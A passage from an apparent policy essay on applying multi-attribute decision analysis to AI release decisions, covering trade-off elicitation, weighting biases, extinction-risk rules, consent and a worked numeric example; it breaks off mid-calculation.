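The analyst can also value every attribute in money. She asks how much extra economic damage the member would accept to prevent 1,000 deaths, and then to prevent 250,000 person-years of unemployment. If the answer is $20 billion both times, the prices are $20 million per death and $80,000 per person-year. It's better to ask about part of the range, because at these prices 10,000 deaths are worth $200 billion, twice the worst economic damage on the scale.

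A good way to check the member's prices is to compare the outcomes directly, without money. Her prices imply that 1,000 deaths and 250,000 person-years of unemployment are equally bad, and she may strongly disagree when she sees the two side by side. The official value of a statistical life gives an outside comparison for her price of a death.

Some trade-offs are easier to elicit without money. Keeney calls two different consequences an "even swap" if people would willingly exchange one for the other. His example is a rule that let US authorities monitor conversations between some prisoners and their lawyers. He supposes that monitoring 1,200 prisoners would give a 10 per cent chance of preventing an attack that kills 50 people, which would save five lives in expectation. If the loss of privacy for 500 prisoners is as bad as one death, the loss for 1,200 is as bad as 2.4 deaths, so the expected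 lives saved outweigh it.

Keeney invented the figure of 500 for illustration, but any figure above 240 prisoners per death, where the two sides balance, leads to the same conclusion on this comparison. He separately treats the precedent the rule would set as equivalent to five million people feeling uneasy about moving around. A release committee could treat a broken safety promise similarly, as long as it has not already counted the resulting deaths.

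Keeney and von Winterfeldt needed explicit trade-offs for their whole homeland security model, because its severity index puts deaths, damage and lost liberties on one scale. An AI committee could use this method, but trade-offs meant for terrorism don't transfer directly. Someone may think differently about giving up civil liberties to stop an attacker than about giving them up to restrict a useful technology.

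### Choice experiments

Many people find it easier to choose between two options than to state an amount. In a choice experiment, each respondent sees options described by levels of the same attributes, picks one, and then does this several more times with different levels. The researcher then fits a statistical model to everyone's choices. In a common version, each option gets a score V, and the probability that a person chooses A over B is

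P(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B))

Suppose the model that best fits the choices lowers an option's score by 0.4 for every 100 deaths and by 0.2 for every $1 billion of damage. On average, respondents treat 100 deaths as equivalent to $2 billion of damage, or $20 million per death. If option A has 100 fewer deaths than option B but $1 billion more damage, its score is 0.2 higher, and the model predicts that about 55 per cent of people will choose it.

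Researchers can catch inattentive respondents by including a pair of options in which one is better on every attribute. They can repeat another pair later to see whether the answers are stable. They can also vary the number of deaths widely. If respondents would pay the same to prevent 100 deaths as to prevent 10,000, they are probably expressing a general attitude.

*Valuing a Homeland Security Policy* (Smith, Mansfield and Clayton, 2008) used a survey of this kind to study protection against shoulder-launched missiles. In 2006, members of a national US internet panel considered a policy of fitting commercial aircraft with lasers that jam the missiles, along with two other policies and the option of no change. Estimates of what each household would pay ranged from $100 to $220 a year. Across roughly 115 million US households, even the lower figure comes to about $11.5 billion a year.

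An earlier analysis by von Winterfeldt and O'Sullivan favoured the same lasers if an attack would cause more than $74 billion of economic losses, its probability over ten years was above 37 per cent, and the lasers cost less than about $14 billion. Smith and colleagues concluded that a programme within those limits would bring large net benefits even at their lowest estimate. But their respondents were answering a hypothetical question and did not have to pay. Their answers also value a whole policy, so converting them into a price per death would require knowing how many deaths the respondents expected the lasers to prevent.

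A survey about releasing an AI model could use pairs like this one:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from misuse over five years | 300 | 200 |
| Deaths from delayed treatment over five years | 0 | 150 |
| Extra income per household per year | $200 | $150 |
| Chance that an AI system disrupts an essential service for more than a day | 2 per cent | 1 per cent |

The options have neutral names because "release" and "delay" would invite respondents to choose based on their opinion of AI in general. Researchers should also ask whether respondents believed the stated chances. Someone who reads "2 per cent" but assumes 20 per cent will seem to care more about disruption than she does.

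To measure a trade-off, a survey must ask people whether they would accept a stated amount of one thing to get a stated amount of another. Asking only how worried they are about AI is not enough. Suppose 80 per cent of respondents are very worried about loss of control and 60 per cent about job loss. Nobody had to give up one thing for another, and the respondents may have imagined anything from a faulty chatbot to the end of civilisation. Asking whether governments should slow AI down comes closer to a choice, but the answers combine people's values with their beliefs about what would happen. An expert's estimate that a catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance does not show how much benefit the expert would give up to avoid it.

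### When the range changes

Suppose new safeguards rule out the largest attacks, so the worst economic damage falls from $100 billion to $10 billion. The member gave the original range 20 points. With linear utility, that is 0.2 points for each $1 billion, so the new range deserves

20 × ($10 billion ÷ $100 billion) = 2 points

The other attributes keep their 80 points, which makes a total of 82. After rescaling, damage has 2.4 per cent of the weight and deaths have 48.8 per cent. The member still considers a death as bad as $20 million of damage. If she left damage at 20 points, each $1 billion would count ten times as much as before, and a death would be only as bad as $2 million of damage.

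The adjustment depends on the shape of the utility function. If harm rises with the square of the damage, a loss of $10 billion is 1 per cent as bad as a loss of $100 billion, and the weight should fall to 0.2 points.

People usually adjust their weights for an attribute's range much less than they should. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) reports two experiments that compared three ways of asking for weights. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, gives the results on an index where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means full adjustment.

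| Method | Adjustment for the range |
|---|---|
| Direct ratings of importance | 0.12 |
| Swing weighting | 0.62 |
| Matching | 0.63 to 0.78 |

Other experiments found smaller adjustments. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* tested two methods, and Monat puts the average adjustment at 0.34. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt had college students weigh the features of apartments and of sites for liquefied natural gas plants, and the range made almost no difference. In another series of six experiments, people responded to the range only in the sixth, which used arbitrary scores that they couldn't relate to anything they knew.

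One explanation is that people think of a plausible range when they hear an attribute's name, and keep using it whatever range the analyst gives them. That is reasonable for someone choosing an apartment, because she knows what rents are like. It's a bigger problem for decisions about AI, where one member may take "economic damage" to mean one bank's losses in an afternoon and another may take it to mean a depression.

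Monat thinks analysts should stop relying on people to adjust, and instead let them state the general importance of each attribute and score the options on a wide scale, from what they consider terrible to what they consider excellent. He tested this on 42 graduate students and staff, who compared three cars priced within $200 of one another. All of them ranked the cars as he expected when they used his method, but with swing weights, six preferred a Cavalier to a Saturn that had better fuel economy and style and cost $100 more.

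Those six may simply have wanted the $100, so their ranking isn't clearly a mistake. Participants' ideas of a terrible price also ranged from $22,000 to $60,000, even though they all knew what cars cost. Committee members would disagree far more about what counts as terrible damage from AI.

Monat's wide scale is still useful if the committee agrees on its ends. The committee can set a range of $0 to $100 billion before it sees the options, keep that range for later decisions, and state it in every swing question. If the weights and scores refer to the same range, doubling the range doubles the weight and halves the difference that each $1 billion makes to the score. These effects cancel, so using swing weights with a wide scale doesn't correct for the range twice, contrary to Monat's objection.

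*Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* warns that if an analyst changes the scale but keeps the attribute weights, the final ranking depends on the choice of scale. This can easily happen in a release decision. If someone proposes a fourth option halfway through, such as publishing the model's weights so that anyone can run it, the worst possible death toll may rise from 10,000 to 50,000. The committee then has to give deaths more weight, even though its members value a life the same as before.

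### Four kinds of misuse and one entry for power

A typical AI risk list might have separate entries for biological misuse, chemical misuse, cyber misuse and fraud, but only one for concentration of power. If the committee used these five entries as attributes, the way the list divides the risks would influence the weights.

When an analyst divides an objective into more detailed parts, the parts together tend to receive more weight than the undivided objective. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) studied this splitting bias in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*. *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) identified 15 studies of weighting, including five that focused on splitting. All five found that splitting changed the weights.

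One explanation is that people don't adjust enough for the range. Each part covers less harm than the whole, so it should get fewer points. Pöyhönen's explanation is that people's numbers often express only a rank order. A member might rank power just above misuse and give them 100 and 90 points, so that power gets 53 per cent of the weight. If the analyst then splits misuse into four, the member might still put power first and give the five entries 100, 90, 80, 70 and 60 points. Power's weight would fall to 25 per cent, although her opinion of it hasn't changed.

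People may also start from equal weights and adjust too little. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* uses this idea in a model for estimating and correcting the bias. Under such a model, the effect of a lopsided list depends on how the analyst asks for the weights. If a member would, on full reflection, give misuse 60 per cent and power 40 per cent, but moves only halfway there from equal weights, she will state 55 and 45.

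| How the analyst asks | All four kinds of misuse | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Her real view | 60 | 40 |
| All five entries at once | 70 | 30 |
| Misuse against power, then the four kinds of misuse | 55 | 45 |

Misuse starts with 80 per cent of the weight if respondents weigh all five entries at once, but with 50 per cent if they compare the two groups first. An analyst could therefore play down concentration of power by splitting misuse into several entries and asking respondents to weigh all the entries at once.

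The evidence for a general pull towards equal weights is weaker than the evidence for the splitting bias. Much of it comes from experiments in which people divided money or probabilities. Weber and colleagues found that the ratio between the largest and smallest weights grew with the number of objectives. Marttunen and colleagues found no sign of the pull in 61 real environmental and energy decisions, though weights from group-by-group questions seemed to depend on how many parts each group had. These cases can't settle the matter, because every decision was different and nobody knows what the unbiased weights would have been.

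Group averages can make the pull towards even weights look stronger than it is. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) point out in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* that averages tend towards even weights and do not describe individuals. If one member gives power a weight of 90 per cent and another gives it 10, the average is 50, which neither of them holds. The committee should publish each member's weights as well as the average.

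The committee avoids part of the problem when it turns the list into objectives, because the four misuse entries disappear. But the same bias can return if the committee lists deaths, injuries, illness and hardship as separate attributes and has only one attribute for power.

The analyst can then ask for weights both ways and show each member the total for every group. Some analysts hide the parts until members have weighted the groups. This stops a group from getting extra weight just because it has more parts, but members may then not know what each group includes. Marttunen and colleagues prefer to start with the parts, because people understand the ranges better that way.

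Warning people about the bias may not be enough. *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis* (Hämäläinen and Alaja, 2008) tested instruction and training with students and local residents in a real case about regulating a lake and river. Marttunen and colleagues cite it as a study in which the bias appeared despite instructions to avoid it. Pöyhönen is more hopeful because in one of her experiments, people who understood the method better showed less bias.

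### Consistency checks and ranges

No single method is reliable enough to use alone. Pöyhönen compared five methods and found that they produced different weights even though they rest on the same theory, because people limit themselves to the numbers each method suggests. In the 1995 experiments on range, matching gave the most important attribute more weight than swing weighting or direct ratings did. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend using several procedures and cross-checking the results. A committee could use swing weighting for all the attributes and then matching for the two or three most important trade-offs.

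The analyst should also check the wording of the questions. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt warn that emotional descriptions can distort weights, so "an AI system is out of control for more than a day" is better than "rogue AI". People may also answer differently when the same consequence is described as a gain or a loss. If a committee member would give up $20 billion of income to save 1,000 lives but would demand $60 billion to accept 1,000 extra deaths, the analyst should ask why. She may believe that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, in which case the committee needs separate attributes for the two. If she does not, the difference comes from the wording.

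In one experiment that Marttunen and colleagues describe, people gave too much weight to a proxy, the level of polluting emissions, compared with the illness the emissions caused. Members may similarly give too much weight to safety norms when these are a proxy for later deaths. The analyst can ask forecasters how many deaths a weaker norm would probably cause, and have members weigh those deaths directly.

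A member whose answers still differ after these checks should report a range. Keeney suggests that people with different perspectives look for a range of acceptable trade-offs and explain their reasons. The range should come from the member's answers, because adding 10 per cent to each side of a preferred number would hide how much those answers vary. It's easier to vary a trade-off, such as dollars per death, than a weight, because raising one weight means lowering others.

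The member whose two sets of matching answers implied $15 million and $40 million per death can still help the committee choose. If full release would bring $20 billion more income than delay but cause 400 more deaths, the two options are equally good at $50 million per death, so full release is better across her whole range. If it would cause 800 more deaths, they are equally good at $25 million, so full release is better at her lower value and delay is better at her higher one.

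## Whose trade-offs count, and what if people refuse to make them

Every method of eliciting trade-offs needs people to answer the questions. For a release decision, they could be the company's leaders, a regulator, technical experts, members of the public or the people most exposed to the consequences. Their answers could differ enough to change which option ranks first, and some people may refuse to answer.

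### The candidates

A company's leaders have the legal power to release the AI model and know it better than outsiders do. But they also care about revenue and competitive position, which count differently in a public value model. Suppose full release would earn the company $8 billion, $7 billion of it from customers leaving competitors. All $8 billion is revenue to the company, but the $7 billion is only a transfer from its competitors, so the public benefits from that part only to the extent that the new service is better or cheaper for the customers who switched.

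A lead over competitors also matters to the public only as a means to other outcomes. The forecasts of what competitors would do under each option already cover the benefit a developer may claim for its lead, which is that a careful company staying ahead keeps a careless one from setting the pace.

Leaders may not be free to act on their own values. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company that pauses alone could lose years of work while its competitors continue. Its investors also expect it to move fast. The paper cites an estimate that Anthropic signed agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in eleven months, much of it committed years ahead.

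A regulator answers to elected politicians and can consider people who will never be the company's customers. When the US Department of Energy was choosing where to bury nuclear waste, it left the value judgements to policymakers for a similar reason. The department's *A Methodology for Aiding Repository Siting Decisions* (1985) says that setting preferences requires considering the values of everyone with a stake, and that this is a policymaker's job. But officials may fear blame for a disaster more than blame for a delayed treatment, and a national regulator has little reason to count deaths abroad.

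Technical experts should estimate the consequences, but their expertise gives their values no extra authority. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) discusses computer scientist Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter", the highest probability of human extinction that a person would accept in return for continued AI development. Aaronson puts his own at 2 per cent. His knowledge of computing may help him judge how likely extinction is, but a nurse or a farmer is just as entitled to say whether a 2 per cent chance is worth taking.

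Members of the public will bear most of the consequences, which is the best reason to ask them. A good question describes the consequences and leaves out the technology, which addresses the common objection that the public knows too little about AI. A more serious problem is that most people have never had to weigh deaths against income, so their first answers may change when they see what those answers imply.

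The people most exposed to a harm may see it differently from everyone else. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2003), in *Sacrificing Civil Liberties to Reduce Terrorism Risks*, asked 95 Harvard law students whether airports should select passengers for extra searches by a profile that included race, or make everyone wait in line. Among those told that the profile would single them out, 63 to 66 per cent of white students supported profiling, depending on the length of the wait, compared with 25 to 38 per cent of nonwhite students. That group included only 16 nonwhite students, so the percentages are rough. Even so, a committee of people who never expect to be searched could easily underestimate the burden.

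The groups exposed to an AI decision have opposing interests. Bookkeepers may lose their jobs if the developer releases the model, and patients may die if it doesn't. Neither group can speak for the other, and everyone is exposed to the risk of extinction. One compromise is to give an exposed group a veto that a higher authority can overrule. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that only a joint resolution of Congress could override a state's or an Indian tribe's opposition to a nuclear-waste site.

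A committee can run the calculation separately with each group's weights, as it would for a range of answers from one member. If the same option comes out best every time, the committee doesn't have to decide whose values are right. If different options come out best, someone with political authority has to choose between the groups, and the separate results show what each group would lose.

### Asking the public

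Researchers in West Germany tried two ways of including outsiders in energy policy. In one, described in *Structuring West Germany's energy objectives* (Keeney, Renn and von Winterfeld, 1987), they interviewed leading representatives of nine organisations, including the Catholic and Lutheran churches, the trade union federation, an industry association and a nature society. They combined the answers into one list of criteria for judging energy systems. Such a list is easier to agree on than a utility function, because churches and industrialists can share it while disagreeing about the weights.

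Keeney, von Winterfeldt and Eppel (1990), in *Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions*, went on to elicit the trade-offs in two "public value forums", which combined focus groups with the formal questions of multi-attribute utility theory. Selected members of the public supplied the values, and experts supplied the facts about each energy policy. The researchers could then compare the policy a participant preferred intuitively with the one implied by her stated values.

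The two often conflicted. Participants were eager to resolve the differences and did so during the forum, moving towards more moderate policies. They may have learned something about their own values, or they may have drifted towards a compromise because other people were in the room. A committee could test this by asking participants again, alone, a month later. The forums were expensive and slow, so the researchers thought they would suit small groups of opinion leaders and stakeholders better than large samples of the public.

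Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a related procedure for ranking risks. Participants read short summaries that describe every risk on the same attributes, such as deaths, illnesses and how uncertain the estimates are. Each person ranks the risks as a whole and also gives weights to the attributes, which the researchers use to calculate a second ranking. Participants compare the two rankings, discuss them as a group and revise their answers. An early test used an imaginary school with hazards ranging from bus accidents to radon. People's two rankings were usually fairly consistent, and group members agreed more after talking.

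The procedure would help a release committee learn which consequences worry people once they know the facts. But a ranking, like a survey of worries, doesn't show what people would give up to reduce a risk, so the committee would still have to elicit trade-offs.

### Separating scores from weights

Dillon and colleagues asked two groups of students and a group of police officers to evaluate six policies on domestic intelligence. Each participant weighted attributes such as privacy and security and scored each policy on them. The groups weighted the attributes differently. People who supported a policy also scored it higher on every attribute than people who found it unacceptable did.

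That second result is suspicious, because a policy that increases surveillance should usually do better on security and worse on privacy. Someone could coherently believe it improves both, but it's unlikely that every policy's supporters happened to be right about all its effects. They probably had an overall opinion first and adjusted the scores to match, which psychologists call a halo effect.

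Suppose a supporter and an opponent of full release both give equal weight to safety and benefits. The supporter scores full release at 80 for safety and 90 for benefits, an average of 85. The opponent scores it at 10 and 40, an average of 25. The whole gap comes from their scores, even though they seem to have very different values. If both instead use an independent panel's scores of 30 for safety and 70 for benefits, they both get an average of 50.

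With the panel's scores fixed, any remaining difference between members' totals must come from their weights. A member who puts 70 per cent of the weight on benefits gets 58, and one who puts 70 per cent on safety gets 42. The committee can discuss that disagreement, whereas with the original totals its members would have argued about values they shared.

Separation also makes it harder for a member to defend a favourite option by quietly improving its scores. Some bias remains because experts have favourite options too, and an executive who knows that a high weight on patients' lives favours release can raise that weight without changing any scores. The committee can limit this by fixing the weights before its members see the forecasts.

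The same division of work can help non-specialists take part in technical decisions. *Multiattribute utility analysis as a framework for public participation* describes an exercise in which stakeholders chose a site for a hazardous-waste facility. It attributes the exercise's success to separating technical judgements about consequences from value judgements about how serious those consequences were.

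### Refusing to trade

Some people won't say how much money is worth a death, however the analyst words the question. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls this a taboo trade-off, because it weighs something people hold sacred, such as a life, against something ordinary, such as money. In one of his experiments, people read about a hospital administrator who could either pay for a boy's operation or spend the money on the hospital's other needs. They disapproved if he chose the other needs, but they thought less of him if he saved the boy after long deliberation than if he did so immediately. When he had to choose which of two boys to save, they thought better of him for deliberating longer.

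So people may refuse a trade-off to show what kind of person they are. An official who publishes a price per death risks the same disapproval as the administrator, even if the number is sensible. The analyst can often avoid this problem by comparing lives with other lives instead of with money. A member who won't put a price on a death from misuse may still be willing to say how many patients' lives saved would justify one such death, and may find that question painful but legitimate.

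Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca call values "protected" when people say they would not trade them for any benefit. People who hold such values often pay little attention to quantity, and may consider destroying a small forest as wrong as destroying a large one. In later experiments by Baron and Sarah Leshner, many people withdrew their absolute statements after trying to think of exceptions. If a committee member says that no loss of control over AI is ever acceptable, an analyst could therefore ask whether she would accept a faulty chatbot staying online for two days. If she would, she is willing to make some trade-offs, and the analyst can look for the point at which a loss of control becomes unacceptable to her.

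The airport survey also shows people trading a right that many describe as absolute against waiting time. Among students who would not be singled out themselves, 45 per cent supported profiling if the alternative was a ten-minute wait for everyone, and 74 per cent supported it if the wait was an hour. Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue that absolute commitments to liberty and to safety can't both be kept, because maximum liberty would allow enormous losses from terrorism and zero terrorism would require giving up most liberties. People therefore have to compromise on at least one, but the 26 per cent who still opposed profiling weren't necessarily confused. They may have valued equal treatment more than avoiding an hour's wait.

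### Goods that may not be comparable

A person might also refuse a trade-off because she thinks neither outcome is better, but they aren't equally good either. Joseph Raz and other philosophers have defended this possibility with an argument about small improvements. Suppose a member has no preference between a richer world under close surveillance and a poorer, freer one, and the analyst then adds $1 billion to the richer world's income. If she had considered the two worlds exactly equal, the extra money should make her prefer the richer one. If she still has no preference, she can't have considered them equal.

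An ordinary utility function can't represent this, because it gives each outcome one number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Ruth Chang describes some such pairs as "on a par", meaning that they are comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equal. A more modest explanation is that the member's preferences are vague and she can't detect a difference as small as $1 billion.

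In both cases, the committee can use a range of weights and treat one option as better only if it wins at every weight in the range. If no option does, the committee still has to choose, because doing nothing amounts to holding the model back.

A committee has to be careful when it makes several such choices in a row. The member above might exchange the richer world with the extra $1 billion for the freer one, because she doesn't consider the freer one worse. She might then exchange the freer world for the richer one without the extra $1 billion, for the same reason. She would end up with the world she started with, minus the $1 billion. A committee that records its earlier choices can notice this and refuse the second exchange.

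### A limit, strict priority or a very large weight

If members believe that no ordinary benefit could make up for human extinction, a decision rule can reflect this in three common ways. A fixed limit rejects any option whose extinction risk is too high. Strict priority ranks options by extinction risk alone and considers other attributes only to break ties. A very large weight keeps extinction in the same sum as the other attributes but makes it count far more.

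Suppose full release would save 2,000 more lives than delay but would add some chance of extinction. The table shows which option each rule selects if the limit on added risk is 1 in 1,000 and extinction counts as a trillion deaths.

| Added chance of extinction | Fixed limit | Strict priority | Very large weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | Release | Delay | Release |
| 1 in 10,000 | Release | Delay | Delay |
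| 1 in 100 | Delay | Delay | Delay |

Under strict priority, a 1-in-a-trillion change in risk outweighs 2,000 lives, or two million. No forecaster can measure risk that precisely. Two options will hardly ever have exactly the same estimated risk, so the number of lives saved would almost never affect the decision. It would depend instead on errors in the twelfth decimal place of the estimates. Häggström suggests that even crossing a street has more than a 1-in-10³⁰ chance of starting a global catastrophe, given how wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 led to a world war. Someone who applied strict priority consistently would therefore have to choose a route to work by its estimated risk of global catastrophe.

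Ignoring differences in risk below, say, one in a million is an obvious fix, but it can leave the committee preferring another option whichever one it picks. Suppose option A adds no risk and saves nobody, B adds a risk of 0.6 in a million and saves 1,000 lives, and C adds a risk of 1.2 in a million and saves 2,000. The committee prefers B to A and C to B, because each difference in risk is too small to count and it therefore chooses the option that saves more lives. But it prefers A to C, because their risks differ by more than one in a million.

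A fixed limit has no such cycles, and people can agree on it without saying what they would accept in exchange for anything sacred. The committee can also set it before anyone is under pressure to release. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices reach a level chosen in advance. But under a limit, every risk below it counts as harmless. In the middle row of the table, the rule allows a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing eight billion people, or 800,000 expected deaths, to save 2,000 lives.

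Risks that each fall under a limit also add up. Häggström warns that if a 2 per cent risk is acceptable for one model, it would presumably be acceptable for the next and for every competitor's model. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving 35 such releases is 0.98³⁵, or about 49 per cent. For 50 releases to carry a total risk of 2 per cent, each could add only about 1 in 2,500. So a limit should cover all releases over a period, and developers or governments have to agree on how to share it.

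Giving extinction a very large weight avoids the sudden jump at a limit and always gives an answer, but that answer depends heavily on the weight. If extinction is as bad as a trillion deaths, saving 2,000 lives justifies at most a 1-in-500-million chance of it. If it is only as bad as the deaths of the eight billion people now alive, the maximum is 1 in 4 million. Häggström cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in future. If they all count, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction amounts to 10 billion expected deaths rather than 8,000. With a weight that large, the rule behaves almost like strict priority, and Häggström considers the argument from future lives an impractical detour.

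The best combination for a release committee is probably a limit on the total risk over several years and a weight that still counts risk below that limit. The limit protects against a badly chosen weight. Without the weight, the committee could ignore 800,000 expected deaths because the risk was within the limit.

### Imposing a risk of extinction without consent

Häggström compares a company releasing a powerful AI model to a taxi driver who wants to jump over an opening drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks his passengers, whereas AI companies have asked hardly any of the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

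Some people conclude that no benefit, including lives saved, can offset such a risk, because the people exposed to it have a right not to be gambled with. Similarly, a high success rate would be a weak defence for a surgeon who operated without the patient's permission.

One reply is that this right would prohibit nearly everything, including power stations and airports, because each person could veto any project that might harm her. But Sven Ove Hansson, whose work Häggström discusses, thinks a weaker rule shouldn't be called informed consent, since individuals would have no right to opt out. Häggström accepts that the medical idea of consent doesn't fit technologies that affect everyone. He still thinks companies need collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He says no such elections have taken place.

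Collective consent would address part of the objection. A vote gives people some control over the risk, and it can show that they would rather give up the benefits than accept it. But a majority that accepts a risk also imposes it on the minority, voters in one country can't consent for another, and children and future generations can't vote.

Another reply is that delay also harms people without their consent, such as patients who will die before a treatment arrives. A defender of the objection can answer that failing to rescue someone is different from endangering her, and that a late treatment still leaves a world in which others can be saved. The reply about delay is stronger if the benefit is a lower risk of extinction. Aaronson defends his 2 per cent partly by arguing that humanity faces many other dangers that AI might help it survive. If he is right, every option exposes people to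 some risk of extinction that they never agreed to. The argument then depends on whether AI would reduce the other dangers by more than it adds, and Häggström puts the burden on developers to show that a release is safe.

Even a firm supporter of the objection must accept some level of risk below which consent isn't required, since otherwise it would rule out everyday acts such as crossing the street. A committee could therefore treat the objection as a limit on what it may approve alone. It might allow releases that add a risk of less than one in a million, and require a public vote or an act of the legislature for anything riskier. The figure would be as open to dispute as any other, but the committee would no longer have to pretend that a large enough profit could replace consent.

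### How the US Department of Energy set its own model aside

In 1986, the U.S. Department of Energy had to choose three of five possible sites for detailed study before building the country's first permanent store for highly radioactive waste. The studies might cost $1 billion per site, according to *A Multiattribute Utility Analysis of Alternative Sites* (Merkhofer and Keeney, 1987), which describes the model built to help the department choose. The department kept facts and values separate by having panels of specialists estimate each site's effects without knowing the trade-offs, and four senior managers set the trade-offs without seeing those estimates (U.S. Department of Energy, 1986). The managers treated a death among the public as equivalent to $4 million of extra cost, and a worker's death to $1 million.

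All five sites did so well on safety after closure that most of the difference between them came from effects before closure. The table gives the total of those effects in millions of dollars, including the dollar equivalent of deaths and other harm, so lower is better.

| Site | All effects | Without costs | Health and safety only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain, Nevada | 9,054 | 154 | 83 |
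| Richton Dome, Mississippi | 10,173 | 203 | 64 |
| Deaf Smith County, Texas | 10,813 | 193 | 74 |
| Davis Canyon, Utah | 11,940 | 300 | 80 |
| Hanford, Washington | 14,492 | 142 | 120 |

The model ranked Hanford last, but the Secretary of Energy chose it along with Yucca Mountain and Deaf Smith County. Leaving out costs moved Hanford to first. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Recommendation by the Secretary of Energy of Candidate Sites for Site Characterization* (1986) explains that costs had determined the ranking, although the official guidelines placed them among the least important considerations and the estimates were preliminary.

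In effect, the Secretary refused to trade money against the other objectives. The guidelines may have encouraged this by ranking costs low without considering how much the sites differed. Building at Hanford instead of Yucca Mountain would have cost the department over $5 billion more, for a gain equivalent to $12 million. With the managers' other trade-offs unchanged, Hanford would have reached the top three only if each dollar of cost counted as less than 1.4 cents.

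Even when costs were left out, the site with the worst score for health and safety, Hanford, ranked first. It did so only because it would do little damage to the environment and local communities. With costs still left out, Hanford would have dropped out of the top three if the managers had valued each death at slightly more than twice their figures.

The Secretary had a better argument, which was that his three sites were in three kinds of rock. The model scored each site separately, and two of its top three were in salt, so a problem with salt could have ruled out both. He was also choosing sites to study, and studying Hanford would cost about as much as studying the others. But weighing these points required an analysis of sets of sites, which the department did not do. Keeney (1987) did that analysis in *An Analysis of the Portfolio of Sites to Characterize*. He estimated that another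 set of three was better by the equivalent of $100 million to $400 million, and that studying the sites one after another would have been better by $1.7 billion to $2 billion.

Gregory and Lichtenstein (1987), in *A Review of the High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository Siting Analysis*, thought the department had done the utility analysis well, although they disagreed with some of its trade-offs. But they called the logic of the final recommendation "weak and unconvincing". One critic told the Los Angeles Times that the choice of Hanford was a "fraud" and speculated that the department had picked it because it already owned the land. This was hard to rule out because the department never said in its official explanation how much less a dollar should count. A release committee that overrides its model could avoid such suspicion by naming the trade-off or forecast it rejects, giving the value it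 would use instead, and showing that the new value leads to its choice.

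## A release decision worked through with numbers

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "critical" for hacking ability, to a limited set of organisations. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users and outside developers would get access within days. OpenAI combined two of the usual release options by giving its customers a restricted model and keeping the strongest hacking functions for a small group of testers.

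In OpenAI's tests, Astra had discovered unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. Defenders can use the same skill to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them, so restricting it also makes defence harder. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI accepted this drawback and expected the limits to stop some agencies and businesses from doing legitimate work on their own defences.

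OpenAI has also tried delaying a release. It released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

When OpenAI explained the Astra release, it described what the model could do and how the safeguards worked, but not how much benefit the company would give up to avoid a given risk. The example below shows how a committee could state that trade-off, using invented figures that are not estimates for Astra.

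### Points, forecasts and totals

The committee uses six attributes. To keep the arithmetic short, it adds the losses, treats harm as rising in a straight line on each attribute, and leaves out any lives the model might save. Its members have answered swing questions and agreed on the points. The last three columns give the expected loss under each option as a share of each attribute's range.

| Attribute | Worst level | Points | Full release | Selected users | Six-month delay |
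|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 10,000 | 20 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| Economic damage | $100 billion | 20 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Benefits forgone | $100 billion | 20 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Job loss | 1 million person-years | 10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Concentration of power | Level 4 | 30 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Lost ability to correct AI systems | Level 4 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

Under these points, a death is as bad as $10 million of damage, and a person-year of unemployment is as bad as $50,000 of damage. A dollar of forgone benefit counts the same as a dollar of damage. The committee lists the two separately only so that readers can see the cost of caution.

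The expected economic damage from full release is $30 billion, or 0.30 of the $100 billion range. That share could come from a certain loss of $30 billion or a 30 per cent chance of losing $100 billion. On the scale for correcting AI systems, a value of 0.02 could come from a 2 per cent chance of level 4, or from a 1 per cent chance of level 4 and a 5 per cent chance of level 3 if level 3 is a fifth as bad.

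The risks under delay are above zero because the developer still releases the model after six months, and the forecasts cover five years from the decision. Selected release does worst on power because a few organisations have capabilities that nobody else can use.

Releasing the model only to selected organisations forgoes less benefit than delay because they can start work at once, and even a small group can do a lot. For example, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model* (Riley, 2026) describes a version of Astra that OpenAI trained for authorised security research and offered to approved customers. An early research campaign with it found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its developer, rated as highly severe. Everyone who uses Firefox benefits from the repairs, including people who will never have access to the model.

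Multiplying each share by its points and adding the results gives the expected loss, so the lowest total is best:

Full release: 0.4 + 6 + 0 + 3 + 1.5 + 2 = 12.9

Selected users: 0.1 + 1.6 + 5 + 1 + 2.4 + 1 = 11.1

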